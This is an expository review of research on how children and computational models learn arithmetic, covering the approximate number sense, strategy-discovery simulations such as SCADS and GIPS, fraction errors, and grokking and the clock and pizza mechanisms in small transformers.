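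#### Arithmetic with few number words

Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested speakers of Mundurukú, a language with no words for numbers beyond five. The Mundurukú could approximately compare and add sets of dots far larger than they could name. In an exact test, they watched dots go into a can and some come out, then had to say or point to how many remained. The answer was always small enough to name, but they still did badly when more than four or five dots had gone in.

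The approximate number system doesn't lead to exact arithmetic without further learning. A lack of number words may not be the only reason the Mundurukú struggled with exact arithmetic, since many also had little schooling and little practice with such tests. The result also doesn't favour Carey's account over the mapping account, because both give number words an essential role.

In *Symbolic Arithmetic Knowledge Without Instruction*, Gilmore, McCarthy and Spelke (2007) tested five- and six-year-olds who knew number words. They gave the children problems such as this: Sarah has 21 candies and gets 30 more, and John has 34. Who has more? The children had not learned any method for adding such numbers, but they chose correctly more often than chance. In this example, picking the person with the largest number mentioned would have given the wrong answer.

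The experiment shows that children can apply their approximate sense of quantity to number words before anyone teaches them column addition. But these children had already mastered counting, so Carey's account can also explain the result. The experiment also leaves open whether estimating helps children learn the exact method later.

### Following both abilities over time

People with a sharper approximate number sense are slightly better at mathematics, as we would expect if that sense supports arithmetic. Schneider, Beeres and colleagues (2017) combined the results of many studies in *Associations of Non-symbolic and Symbolic Numerical Magnitude Processing with Mathematical Competence* and found an average correlation of about 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variance in mathematical skill. The correlation could arise because a sharp number sense helps with mathematics, because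 mathematics sharpens number sense, or because something else, such as attention, helps with both.

Measuring both abilities more than once can help separate the first two possibilities. Mussolin and colleagues tested 57 children aged three and four, and again seven months later. Children who knew more about number words and digits at the start were better at comparing quantities later, but early skill at comparing quantities did not significantly predict later knowledge of number words and digits.

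Shusterman and colleagues tested 42 preschoolers monthly for up to six months. Improvements in number sense were most closely associated with acquiring the cardinal principle, not with learning individual words such as "two". Learning to count properly may therefore sharpen the approximate sense. Alternatively, children who begin to understand counting may also begin to understand the instruction to choose the set with more dots.

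A study of older children found the opposite pattern. He, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *New Evidence on Causal Relationship between Approximate Number System (ANS) Acuity*, tested 162 Beijing pupils from grades 3 to 5 and retested most of them twice over the following year. In their statistical model, number sense predicted later arithmetic, while arithmetic did not predict later number sense.

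The correlations in the paper suggest that the effect was stronger in the second half of the year, although the model treated it as equal in both halves. After allowing for pupils' earlier arithmetic scores, the correlation between number sense and arithmetic six months later was about 0.02 in the first half and about 0.23 in the second.

The arithmetic test may also have rewarded estimation. Pupils had two minutes to answer as many multiplication problems as they could, choosing from four options for each. For 3 × 32, the options were 66, 96, 56 and 86. All four end in 6, so working out the last digit doesn't help, but a rough idea of the size rules out 56 and 66. A pupil with a good sense of quantity could do well on such problems without being any better at exact multiplication.

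### Training the number sense

Training gives a more direct test of cause and effect. Park and Brannon (2013) reported an encouraging result in *Training the Approximate Number System Improves Math Proficiency*. Szkudlarek and Brannon (2018) describe the task in *Approximate Arithmetic Training Improves Informal Math Performance in Low Achieving Preschoolers*. An adult watches one set of dots and then another move behind a box, imagines the total, and compares it with a visible third set.

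In the 2013 study and a follow-up, adults who practised this task improved more at ordinary arithmetic than adults who had no training or who practised general knowledge, ordering numerals, a visual memory task, or comparing dots without adding them.

*Failure to Replicate the Benefit of Approximate Arithmetic Training for Symbolic Arithmetic Fluency in Adults* (Szkudlarek, Park and Brannon, 2021) reports four experiments with 318 adults. One compared the training with a control task that made similar demands on working memory, and two used larger samples to repeat the original experiments, which had found a benefit. In all four, the training improved arithmetic no more than the control tasks did. Two of the three researchers had designed the original training, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the failure to replicate.

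#### Trials with children

Adults already know how to add, so training might matter more for children who are still learning. In an earlier trial, preschoolers who played a tablet version of the dot task gained more on a general test of early mathematics than those who played a picture-memory game. Szkudlarek and Brannon then compared the dot game with two commercial games, one for recognising numerals and one for recognising letters. They gave 158 preschoolers ten 12-minute sessions.

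Children who started with low mathematics scores gained from the dot game, while those who started with high scores gained from the symbol games. The dot game improved only informal mathematics, such as counting and simple story problems, not formal skills such as naming numerals.

One part of the informal test closely resembled the game. An experimenter hid three tokens under a card, added two more, and asked the child to put out the same number. Some of the gain may therefore reflect practice with hidden objects, although the test also included spoken addition problems. The result is still useful for teaching, because a game without numerals may help some children understand what addition means before they can calculate.

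In *Effects of Non-Symbolic Approximate Number Practice on Symbolic Numerical Abilities*, Khanum, Hanif and colleagues (2016) tested a much shorter intervention in a school in Islamabad. First graders practised adding either dots or line lengths for 60 trials and did written additions in the same session. The dot group finished the additions faster, as in an earlier American study by Daniel Hyde, Khanum and Elizabeth Spelke.

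However, 12 of the 31 children in the dot group did not complete the Pakistani experiment, compared with 5 of the 28 in the line group. That difference could be due to chance, but if slower children were more likely to drop out, the dot group would look faster without having learned anything. In the American study, dot practice improved addition without sharpening number sense. Khanum and colleagues suggest that such practice may just direct children's attention to number for a while.

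Szkudlarek and Brannon describe a large trial in India that combined approximate arithmetic with geometry games. A year later, the children were still better at tasks without number symbols, but the training had not improved their symbolic mathematics.

*A multilevel meta-analysis on the causal effect of approximate number system training* (2021) combined 33 results from 11 studies with 754 participants. The average benefit for symbolic mathematics was 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.22. Adjusting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects reduced the estimate to −0.04, but the interval widened to between −0.58 and 0.50, so a small benefit remains possible. A simple two-group trial would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11.

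#### Training arithmetic instead

Lindskog, Winman and Poom (2016), in *Arithmetic Training Does Not Improve Approximate Number System Acuity*, tested whether arithmetic training improves approximate number sense, rather than the reverse, with 46 humanities students. Over six 45-minute sessions, the average number of problems the trained students solved per session rose from 185 to 303. Their ability to compare numbers of dots did not improve relative to a control group that did two sessions without feedback.

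This is evidence that practice with calculation doesn't sharpen the approximate number sense in adults. It doesn't rule out an effect of learning to count, which these students had done long before. Their scores on the dot test were also only moderately reliable, so the experiment could have missed a small change.

### Correcting estimates on a number line

The training trials test whether practice with quantities improves arithmetic. Researchers also study how children connect written numbers with quantities by having them mark where a number belongs on a line from 0 to 1,000. Young children tend to spread out the small numbers and squeeze the large ones together, roughly as a logarithmic scale does. A logarithmic scale puts 150 about where 725 belongs on an evenly spaced line, because the logarithm of 150 is about 72.5% of the logarithm of 1,000. Older children space the numbers evenly.

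Opfer and Siegler (2007), in *Representational Change and Children's Numerical Estimation*, tested whether correcting second graders' mistakes could shift their number-line estimates from a logarithmic pattern to a linear one. They predicted that feedback near 150 would have the greatest effect, because the two patterns differ most at about 145, and the results confirmed this. The change was often abrupt, sometimes after a single correction, and it affected estimates along the whole line.

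A large, visible error prompted the change here, unlike in the discovery of counting-on. The change also spread much faster than would be expected from the overlapping waves account.

It is less clear what changed. Barth and Paladino (2011), in *The Development of Numerical Estimation*, argue that children judge a number as a proportion of the whole line, and so need to know how large the endpoint is. On this view, a child who sees the correct place for 150 may learn how to use the endpoint of 1,000, while the underlying sense of quantity stays the same. In either case, evenly spaced estimates are still approximate, and a child who can place 85 to within the width of a pencil mark may be unable to calculate 47 + 38.

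*Number-line estimation training in preschoolers supports early mathematical development* reports a more recent experiment in which brief training improved both estimation and early mathematics. Symbolic skill predicted later skill with quantities, and skill with quantities predicted later symbolic skill. The second link seemed stronger after training, but that finding came from post hoc analyses. The training also used number symbols, so its benefits can't be credited to the approximate number sense alone.

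### Distance and size effects in neural networks

Researchers have looked for the same effects in language models. A transformer takes the same number of steps to compare 1 with 9 as to compare 8 with 9, so it has no direct equivalent of reaction time. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) instead measured how similar a model's internal activity was for each pair of numbers from 1 to 9, assuming that more similar activity would make a pair harder to tell apart. By this measure, BERT and Qwen2.5-Math had strong distance effects, but the size effect in Qwen2.5-Math depended on the sentence around the number.

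Over wider ranges, models' internal activity often places larger numbers closer together, as young children do on number lines, though whether this compression appears can depend on the method of analysis. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found compression along the direction in which a model's activity varied most, but not along the direction that best predicted the number.

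Researchers also tested strings of random letters, grouped by length to match the numbers. In one model, Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings had almost the same compressed spacing as the numbers, although this spacing accounted for less of the variation in activity than it did for numbers. Some of the apparent number line may therefore come from the length of the written numeral, which grows roughly with the logarithm of the number. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) also reports distortions where the number of digits changes, such as between 99 and 100.

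#### From internal spacing to behaviour

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found compressed spacing in three mid-sized models, then tested whether they behaved like people by asking them to choose the larger of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama and Qwen did better as the ratio between the quantities increased, and their estimated Weber fractions, 0.20 and 0.18, were in the human range. The estimates were imprecise, particularly Qwen's, which had a confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.53. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

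Two systems can have similar Weber fractions (w) and still perform differently. The formula for people gives about 57% correct at a ratio of 1.05 and almost 100% at a ratio of 3 when w is 0.20. Llama's accuracy rose only from 75% to 89%. When the quantities appeared as digits, Llama and Qwen were right 99.9% of the time. Their errors on "three dozen" probably came more from converting the words than from an imprecise sense of quantity.

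Cacioli also changed Llama's internal activity along the direction that tracked magnitude. In an early layer, this shifted the probability of the model's answers by about 3 percentage points, four times as much as changes in random directions. In a later layer, where the compressed spacing was clearest, the change had little more effect than a random one. Clear spacing alone is not evidence that the model uses it to compare numbers, though the later layers may use magnitude in a way this method can't detect.

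#### Why these effects do not reveal where exact arithmetic came from

A network can develop distance effects without learning any arithmetic. In *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2025) trained a network to sort photographs into categories and, after each of 90 passes through the training images, tested it on pictures of one to nine objects. Distance and ratio effects were absent at first and grew stronger with training, while the size effect remained weaker. Finding such effects in a network that can also add is therefore not evidence that its addition developed from them.

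Even in people, these effects may have more than one source. Adults are slower to compare 65 with 71 than 65 with 91, which many psychologists take as a sign that digits activate the approximate number system. *Symbolic Number Comparison Is Not Processed by the Analog Number System* disputes this, arguing that the distance and size effects for digits differ from those for dots. In language models, the effects could also come from the training text. Cacioli counted whole numbers up to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that small ones were far more common, which could favour a code that separates small numbers more finely.

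Researchers would need to show that a sense of approximate magnitude contributed to the development of exact arithmetic to claim that one grew from the other. Anthropic traced a path for rough size in Claude, but this only shows that the trained model uses an estimate when it adds, not that estimation helped it learn to add exactly.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) came closer to a developmental test in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, though they studied comparison rather than arithmetic. They asked seven small language models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, although a probe could read the correct answer from their internal activity with over 90% accuracy.

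Further training on examples raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. When the researchers also trained the models' internal activity to make the comparison easier for a probe to read, the average rose to 95%, though one model did slightly worse. Improving this internal information seems to have helped most of the models answer. But the added training targeted which number was larger, not the approximate size of each. A corresponding experiment on arithmetic would disrupt a network's approximate magnitudes early in training and check whether exact addition was delayed or never appeared.

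## Simulating how a child changes strategy

Since the 1980s, psychologists have written programs that learn to add in order to work out which processes could produce the changes they observe in children. They can run the same program twice and change only how well it counts, which they can't do with a child. The programmers always supply something at the start, usually a few strategies and a rule for choosing among them, and these don't count as things the program learned.

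### How counting trains memory

Siegler and Jeff Shrager published the best-known of these models in 1984. It explains why a child recalls the answers to some problems and works out others by counting, without assuming that the child thinks about which strategy to use. *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) describes how the model works.

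For each problem, the model stores a distribution of associations, which is a list of possible answers, right and wrong, with a strength for each. The model first searches this memory, and the chance that it retrieves an answer equals that answer's share of the total strength. It outputs the answer only if the answer's strength exceeds a confidence threshold. Otherwise it searches again, up to a set number of times, and then falls back on counting. Whichever answer it outputs gains strength, right or wrong, whether it came from memory or counting.

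Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child solving 3 + 4 starts with a strength of 2 for the answer 7 and 1 each for 5, 6 and 8. The threshold is 9, and the child searches memory once per problem. Each time the child states an answer, that answer's strength rises by 1. When the child counts, eight answers in ten are right.

The first search has a 40% chance of bringing up 7, but a strength of 2 is far below the threshold, so the child counts. Over the first ten attempts, the child says "seven" eight times, "six" once and "eight" once. The answer 7 now has a strength of 10 out of a total of 15, so from here on two searches in three bring up 7 and the child says it at once. In the remaining third the child still counts, and since most counts also end at 7, searching and counting now both strengthen that answer. The table shows how this might continue.

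| Times answered | Strength of 5 | Strength of 6 | Strength of 7 | Strength of 8 | Chance of recalling 7 on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% (below threshold) |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 67% |
| 30 | 1 | 3 | 29 | 2 | 83% |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 98 | 3 | 93% |

The child never decides to stop counting. The model tries recall first from the very beginning, and after enough practice recall starts to succeed.

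A child who counts correctly only half the time would take longer, needing about 16 attempts for the correct answer, 7, to reach a strength of 10. By then 6 and 8 would have strengths of about 5 each, and a search would bring up 7 only 48% of the time. Siegler calls it somewhat ironic that the program stops counting sooner when it counts more accurately. Children who count more accurately also recall more answers correctly, which fits the model but would also be true if some children were simply better at both.

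Children's mistakes provide better evidence. A child who works out 8 × 4 by repeated addition may add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36. Children also make this type of error when they recall answers from memory, as we would expect if they had stored the results of their own miscounts.

#### Choosing among several strategies

The 1984 model always tried retrieval first. Siegler described a more general version in 1988, which chooses among three built-in strategies: counting from one, counting on from the larger number, and retrieval. The program records how fast and how accurate each strategy has been, both on the current problem and overall, and chooses strategies with better records more often. Because a new strategy has no record, the program gives it temporary "novelty points" so that it gets tried.

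The program learned from these records to match strategies to problems much as children do. Counting on takes a tenth as many counts as counting from one for 9 + 1, but half as many for 5 + 5. Young children find each count harder when they start from a number other than one, so Siegler made those counts slower and more prone to error in the program. The program came to favour counting on for 9 + 1 and counting from one for 5 + 5, until it could recall both answers. The learning rule can account for this match between strategy and problem only with an assumption about difficulty that came from studies of children.

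In both versions, the learner moves from an exact procedure to memory. For a child this is progress, because recall is faster and the child can still count when memory fails. So a learner that relies increasingly on recall is not necessarily learning badly, and development doesn't always move towards exact procedures.

### Do adults really stop counting?

In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman found that first graders took about 410 milliseconds longer to add two numbers for each extra unit in the smaller number, while adults took only 20 milliseconds longer. They thought 20 milliseconds was too short for a count. They suggested that adults recall the answer about 95% of the time and count at the first graders' speed on the rest, which would average about 20 milliseconds per unit (5% of 410). Other psychologists doubt that the final step is retrieval.

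Uittenhove and colleagues gave 90 adults all 81 additions with numbers from 1 to 9, six times each, and asked about their strategies in a separate session. Among the small problems that people said they had solved by recall, solution times still rose in a straight line with the size of the numbers when both were between 1 and 4. Times for the other small problems were compatible with recall. They propose that adults run through very short counts automatically, so fast that they mistake the counting for recall.

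Defenders of retrieval can reply, based on the 1984 model, that larger sums may have flatter distributions of associations because children practise them less and miscount them more. Adults would then take longer to recall them. This makes the slope hard to interpret, though it doesn't directly explain why the pattern should change when a number exceeds 4. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, still describe the debate as heated.

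*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a program in which practice both speeds up counting and strengthens memory. The modellers built in both strategies and a rule that chooses between them based on how long each should take. They compared the program with adults who spent three weeks learning "alphabet arithmetic", in which A + 2 = C. Like these adults, the program memorised the larger problems first.

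The 1984 model of preschoolers' addition did the opposite, retrieving answers from memory first on the smallest problems. Both results make sense given what the learners could already do. Preschoolers often miscount large sums and so store wrong answers. Adults rarely miscount, but larger problems take them longer to count, so memory overtakes counting sooner on those problems. At the end of the simulated training, the model still used both counting and retrieval.

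### Inventing a new way to count

None of these programs can invent a strategy that its programmers left out. *SCADS* (1998) describes the Strategy Choice And Discovery Simulation, which Shrager and Siegler built to explain how children discover shortcuts. They gave it the sum strategy that children learn at school, a memory for answers, a part that proposes new strategies, and a filter that rejects bad proposals.

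The program proposes new strategies by detecting redundant work. A child using the sum strategy for 2 + 3 counts every finger twice, once as part of the 2 or the 3 and once as part of the total. Removing the repetition gives the single-count shortcut that the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study invented. But an unguided search for shorter methods would also produce bad ones, such as counting the 2 twice and ignoring the 3. The filter uses knowledge of what an addition strategy must achieve to reject such proposals before the program tries them.

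SCADS discovered its strategies in the same order as the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study and, like them, did so without first failing. It also used each new strategy on a narrow range of problems at first, then on a wider range after working on challenging problems.

In *Two Plus Three Is Five*, Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014) object that nobody has explained where the filter that judges new strategies comes from. A child would need to know a good deal about addition to judge a new way of adding, and the child is still learning this. They also point out that SCADS changes strategy much faster than children do.

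Some evidence supports the filter. *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains*, a 1994 paper by Siegler and Kevin Crowley, reports that five-year-olds who did not yet count on from the larger number judged this strategy to be smarter than an equally unfamiliar but invalid one, and just as smart as their own method. So they could tell a good strategy from a bad one when an adult showed them both. This doesn't establish that they screen their own ideas in the same way, or that such screening is why they avoid bad strategies.

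#### Discovery by dropping conditions

Jones and VanLehn showed that a program can discover the counting-on strategy without such a filter. They gave their General Inductive Problem Solver (GIPS) 16 operators for addition, which are elementary actions such as starting or ending a count. Each operator has conditions that must normally hold before the program carries it out. The programmers set up the operators to produce the sum strategy together.

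In its initial strategy, GIPS finishes counting out the left hand when its spoken count reaches the number assigned to that hand. Over many problems, the number of raised fingers always matches the spoken count at this point, so GIPS adds the match to the conditions of the operator that ends the count. Later it tries ending the count as soon as enough fingers are raised, before the spoken count reaches the assigned number. The answer is still correct, so GIPS drops the condition about the spoken count.

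Without this condition, GIPS no longer uses the spoken count to tell when a hand is finished, so it no longer resets the count to zero between hands. For 2 + 3 it now uses the same shortcut, counting "1, 2" on the left hand and continuing with "3, 4, 5" on the right.

Next, GIPS changed the order of the numbers. A child who raises a first, second and third finger while saying "3, 4, 5" has to cope with two conflicting sets of numbers. Jones and VanLehn assumed that this causes mistakes, so they made the program fail sometimes when the larger number was on the right hand. GIPS then learned to put the larger number on the left.

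Finally, GIPS tries ending the left-hand count before raising any fingers. This works too, so it drops the condition about raised fingers and counts on from the larger number. When it tries to end the right-hand count early, it gets wrong answers, so it keeps that condition.

GIPS has no principles of addition or counting. Jones and VanLehn write that for the program the sum strategy is "just a song that has to be sung the right way". GIPS avoids bad strategies only because a person tells it whether each attempt worked. The children in Siegler and Jenkins's study got similar feedback, so it is fair to compare the program with them.

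Besides supplying the operators and the feedback, Jones and VanLehn had to hand-code the interference between fingers and counting, and to save time they built in the habit of counting whenever a finger goes up. They did not try to model how gradually children adopt a strategy after discovering it.

#### Discovery by reward

Hansen and colleagues built a third kind of program, which learns from rewards. It covers only the ten additions with sums up to 5. At each step it chooses among five actions, such as counting out one of the numbers or saying the next number while raising a finger. It gets a reward for the right answer, and the reward is worth more the sooner it comes. The researchers started it with the sum strategy, a memory for answers like the one in the 1984 model, and a weak tendency to keep counting once it had begun.

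This tendency leads to the shortcut. After counting "1, 2" for the first number, the program sometimes continues with "3, 4, 5". Later it begins to recall the result of counting out the first number instead of counting it again. Starting with the larger number saves more time and so earns a higher reward, which leads the program to adopt counting on. The program got 13.4% of its answers wrong, close to the 15% in Siegler and Jenkins's study, and did not produce faulty strategies such as counting one number twice.

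The program stops at 5 because it recognises 5 as the answer to 2 + 3, while SCADS keeps track of how much of the second number it has counted. Children using either method would sound the same on 2 + 3, but keeping track is an exact procedure that would also work for 6 + 3. A child who stops when the number feels right is partly relying on memory, and would have trouble with a sum whose answer was unfamiliar.

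Hansen and colleagues' program also uses a separate table to learn which action to take for each of its ten problems, so it doesn't discover one strategy that it can use on all of them. They suggest replacing the tables with a neural network that could share what it learns between problems.

#### Four explanations for one sequence

In a more recent paper, *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development*, Merrick Giles, Andrew Perfors and Francis Mollica propose that children first try to reconstruct the method an adult shows them, and then look for faster or more accurate methods. Their model searches among possible programs for addition, with a built-in preference for simpler ones. It follows the same developmental path as children whether it has to improve its speed or its accuracy, and it never rewrites an existing strategy.

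Programs that remove redundant steps, drop unnecessary conditions, follow rewards or search for simple programs can all reproduce children's progress from counting everything to counting on. Each mechanism is sufficient, given what its programmers supplied. A good fit to the sequence therefore doesn't show which mechanism children use, and it is no evidence about a learner that lacks the supplied parts.

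Researchers can test the explanations against each other where their predictions differ. According to Hansen and colleagues, children who have just begun to use the shortcut should sometimes count past the right answer because they fail to recognise it. Siegler and Jenkins occasionally saw children do this, but did not report how often. A more direct test would be to give such children sums with answers they are unlikely to recognise. If they still stop at the right number, they must be keeping track.

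### Correct procedures on the wrong problems

A learner can carry out every step of a procedure correctly and still get the wrong answer by using it on the wrong kind of problem. To multiply 2/5 by 1/5, a pupil should multiply the top numbers and the bottom numbers to get 2/25. A pupil who keeps the 5 on the bottom, as when adding fifths, gets 2/5.

*A computational model of fraction arithmetic* (2017), by David Braithwaite, Aryn Pyke and Siegler, introduced a program called FARRA (Fraction Arithmetic Reflects Rules and Associations) to explain such errors. The researchers built in the procedures and let the program carry a procedure over from one operation to another. They then gave it the problems from a widely used textbook series. The program learned from these problems how strongly to associate each procedure with each type of problem, and it was more likely to choose a procedure with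 a stronger association.

Textbooks gave very uneven practice in multiplying fractions. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Rational Number Arithmetic*, Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler report that 29% of the fraction arithmetic problems were multiplications with unequal denominators, such as 3/5 × 1/4, while only 1% were multiplications with equal denominators, such as 3/5 × 1/5. The same procedure solves both, but children in a 2013 study got 58% of the problems with unequal denominators right and only 37% of those with equal denominators. A pupil who almost never multiplies fractions with equal denominators has little chance to learn that keeping the denominator is a mistake.

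FARRA's most common wrong answer also matched the children's on 14 of the 16 problems in the 2013 study. When the researchers varied FARRA's settings for learning and choice, some versions used correct procedures throughout, some used one procedure for everything, and some switched between procedures. These patterns accounted for 90% of the children.

The link between practice and accuracy does not by itself show that uneven practice causes the errors. Multiplications with equal denominators are rare in textbooks, but they also look more like the additions that pupils confuse them with, and either could cause the errors. Adding more of these problems to some pupils' textbooks would help distinguish the two explanations.

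Decimals provide another test because the procedures are different. In textbooks, 95% of decimal additions and subtractions involve two decimals, while 61% of multiplications and divisions combine a decimal with a whole number. In three sets of data, children did better on whichever kind was more common, but some of the rarer problems were also longer. Braithwaite and colleagues therefore tested 92 sixth and eighth graders on addition and multiplication problems of matched complexity, and the children were again more accurate on the kinds of problems that are practiced more. Most of their errors came from using a strategy meant for another operation or type of number.

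One common error is to line up the last digits in 5.1 + 0.46 and get 0.97, which is smaller than 5.1. Children know that this can't be right. In an earlier study, sixth and eighth graders were correct 95% of the time on questions such as whether 6 + 0.182 is greater than 6. Children who made the error could have caught it with a rough sense of size, but they didn't use it to check their calculations.

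Secondary school children can know enough to reject a bad method and still use it, which weakens the case for the filter in SCADS. Five-year-olds can judge strategies that an adult shows them, but we can't infer from this that they filter their own.

In FARRA, learners have difficulty choosing a procedure rather than carrying it out. If that is right, a learner who makes errors on one type of problem may still have an exact procedure for it. Researchers should also check whether the learner carries out the procedure correctly on a more familiar type.

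### Neural networks that model children

The programs described so far store their associations in tables or lists. In *A Small Math Model* (2025), Roussel Rahman and Shrager, the co-author of the 1984 model, rebuilt that model as a small neural network. The network counts up and adds with numbers from 1 to 5. It represents each number as a list of values that training adjusts, so what it learns about a number in counting can affect how it adds.

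The network assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its confidence depends on the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, while one answer at 97% and three at 1% have about 0.24 bits. If the network is not confident enough about an addition, it counts on its "fingers" and trains on the result. If it is unsure about the next number in a count, it receives the right answer, as a child might from a parent.

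The 1984 model assumed the effects of counting experience, but here the network had to learn to count. Counting practice began at the start of training, and the researchers varied when addition began. After an initial plateau, accuracy rose rapidly as finger counting increased to its peak. Accuracy then climbed slowly towards 100%, while finger counting returned in several smaller peaks before disappearing.

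When addition training began too early, the network did not yet count well enough for finger counting to help, and the two skills interfered with each other. More training soon overcame this. The network's early answers to 3 + 4 show the source of the interference. They included 3 and 4, which repeat a number from the problem, and 5, which follows 3 and 4 when counting. Others, such as 6, 8 and 9, came from miscounts. By the end, the network assigned nearly all the probability to 7.

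Rahman and Shrager built in recall, the finger-counting routine, the confidence check that switches between them, and a schedule that moves from easier to harder problems. The network learned the counting sequence and the sums. Numbers from 1 to 5 give only 25 additions, so it could have reached near-perfect accuracy by memorising all of them. Like the 1984 model, the network moves from a procedure to memory. Its rise and fall in finger counting gives no reason to expect a similar pattern in a transformer trained only on sums and their answers, because that transformer has no finger-counting routine.

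#### Learning to carry

A model of how a child adds larger numbers has to handle carrying. In *Towards a curriculum for neural networks to simulate symbolic arithmetic*, Lozano Iglesias, Spitzer and colleagues built a network for adding numbers up to 99. One module finds the last digit of the sum of two digits, a second decides whether that sum is at least 10, and a third combines their outputs into the answer. The researchers also supplied the tens and ones as separate inputs, so the network did not have to discover place value or the need to carry.

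It did have to learn which digits belong together. The first two modules process all four pairings of a digit from one number with a digit from the other, including useless ones such as the 3 and 7 in 35 + 47. The third module has to learn to ignore the useless pairings and add the carry from 5 + 7 to the sum of 3 and 4.

The researchers compared two ways of training the model, each with a million presentations of problems. The step-by-step version trained the two single-digit modules first and then the combining module, while the other trained all three together. Only the step-by-step version learned to add well. Like adults, it made more errors on problems with a carry or a large sum.

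Lozano Iglesias and colleagues conclude that structured, incremental learning is important, but the two versions differed in more than the order of training. In the step-by-step version, the single-digit modules received the correct last digits and carries as targets. In the all-at-once version, the only targets were the digits of the final answer. The step-by-step version also adjusted the last-digit module 3,000 times, compared with 1,000 in the other version. The step-by-step version's advantage may therefore have come from the correct intermediate targets or the additional adjustments, rather than from learning easy things first.

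Large sums were harder for the network, but the researchers acknowledge that this could be because they showed it large sums less often. They did this to reflect how often people meet such sums, and a problem with a sum of 20 came up about twice as often as one with a sum of 90. The effect of carrying is more informative, because they did not make problems with a carry rarer on purpose.

Even with these parts built in, the network can't fully represent column addition. Its third module only multiplies the other modules' outputs by fixed weights and adds them up. For 35 + 47, this correctly gives 7 + 1 = 8 in the tens place. For 45 + 57, the same weights give 9 + 1 = 10 in the tens place, when the module should write 0 and carry 1 to the hundreds. The test problems all had sums below 100, so this fault could not show up.

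## Training small networks until a general solution replaces memorized answers

Rahman and Shrager gave their network a finger-counting routine, and Lozano Iglesias and colleagues gave theirs separate inputs for tens and ones. Other researchers supply only problems and answers, then look inside the trained network to find its method. They have mostly studied modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Five hours after 10 o'clock, a clock shows 3 because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 5 = 3 (mod 12).

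The experiments usually replace 12 with a prime number such as 113. The numbers from 0 to 112 make 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. Researchers train a network on some of these sums and test it on the rest. Each number is a single token without digits, so at the start of training 47 is no more related to 48 than to any other number. A network can fit the training sums by storing their answers, but this doesn't help with the other sums, where a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. High accuracy on unseen sums is therefore good evidence of a general solution.

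### A long delay before generalisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables like this for a dozen operations. Their best-known example is division mod 97, where a/b means the number that gives a when multiplied by b. The network trained on half the table and fitted that half in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. The researchers called this late rise in accuracy grokking.

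The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For one operation, combining rearrangements of five objects, a network trained on about 25–30% of the table needed 40–50% more training to generalise for each percentage point removed. At that rate, removing five points would make training take about six times as long. With much more data, accuracy on the training problems and the unseen ones rose almost together. Grokking is therefore most dramatic when a network has barely enough data to generalise. On x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), networks never generalised within the steps allowed, even with 95% of the table.

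### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums mod 113. It fitted those sums early and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them. By then it was adding numbers by rotating around a circle, and it did this with two identities from school trigonometry:

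cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

A clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30° further round from 12, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The network doesn't store the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines, which give a point's position on the circle. For 10 these are 0.5 and −0.866, and for 5 they are −0.866 and 0.5. The identities then give the position of the sum:

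- cosine: 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0
- sine: (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The method doesn't need to subtract 12, because angles start again from 0° at 360°.

The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, so the right answer always scores highest. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

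With 113 numbers on a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, and a small error could make the network choose one of them. The network avoids this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Nanda and colleagues found five, on which consecutive numbers are 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn apart. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5 if all circles count equally. The next number up scores 0.71 on the first circle but −0.97 on the last, for a total of about −2 across all five.

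Several tests supported this description. A formula using only these five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Ablations also showed that the network relied on the circles. It did much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and slightly better when they removed every frequency except those five.

### The pizza method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can reach the same answers by different methods. They called the rotation method the "clock" and the alternative the "pizza". Both place the numbers on circles, but the pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

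On the clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 5 is at 225°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The point halfway between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, is at 45° and close to the edge. Doubling either angle leads to 90°, the position of 3. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the network has to find the one closest to the midpoint.

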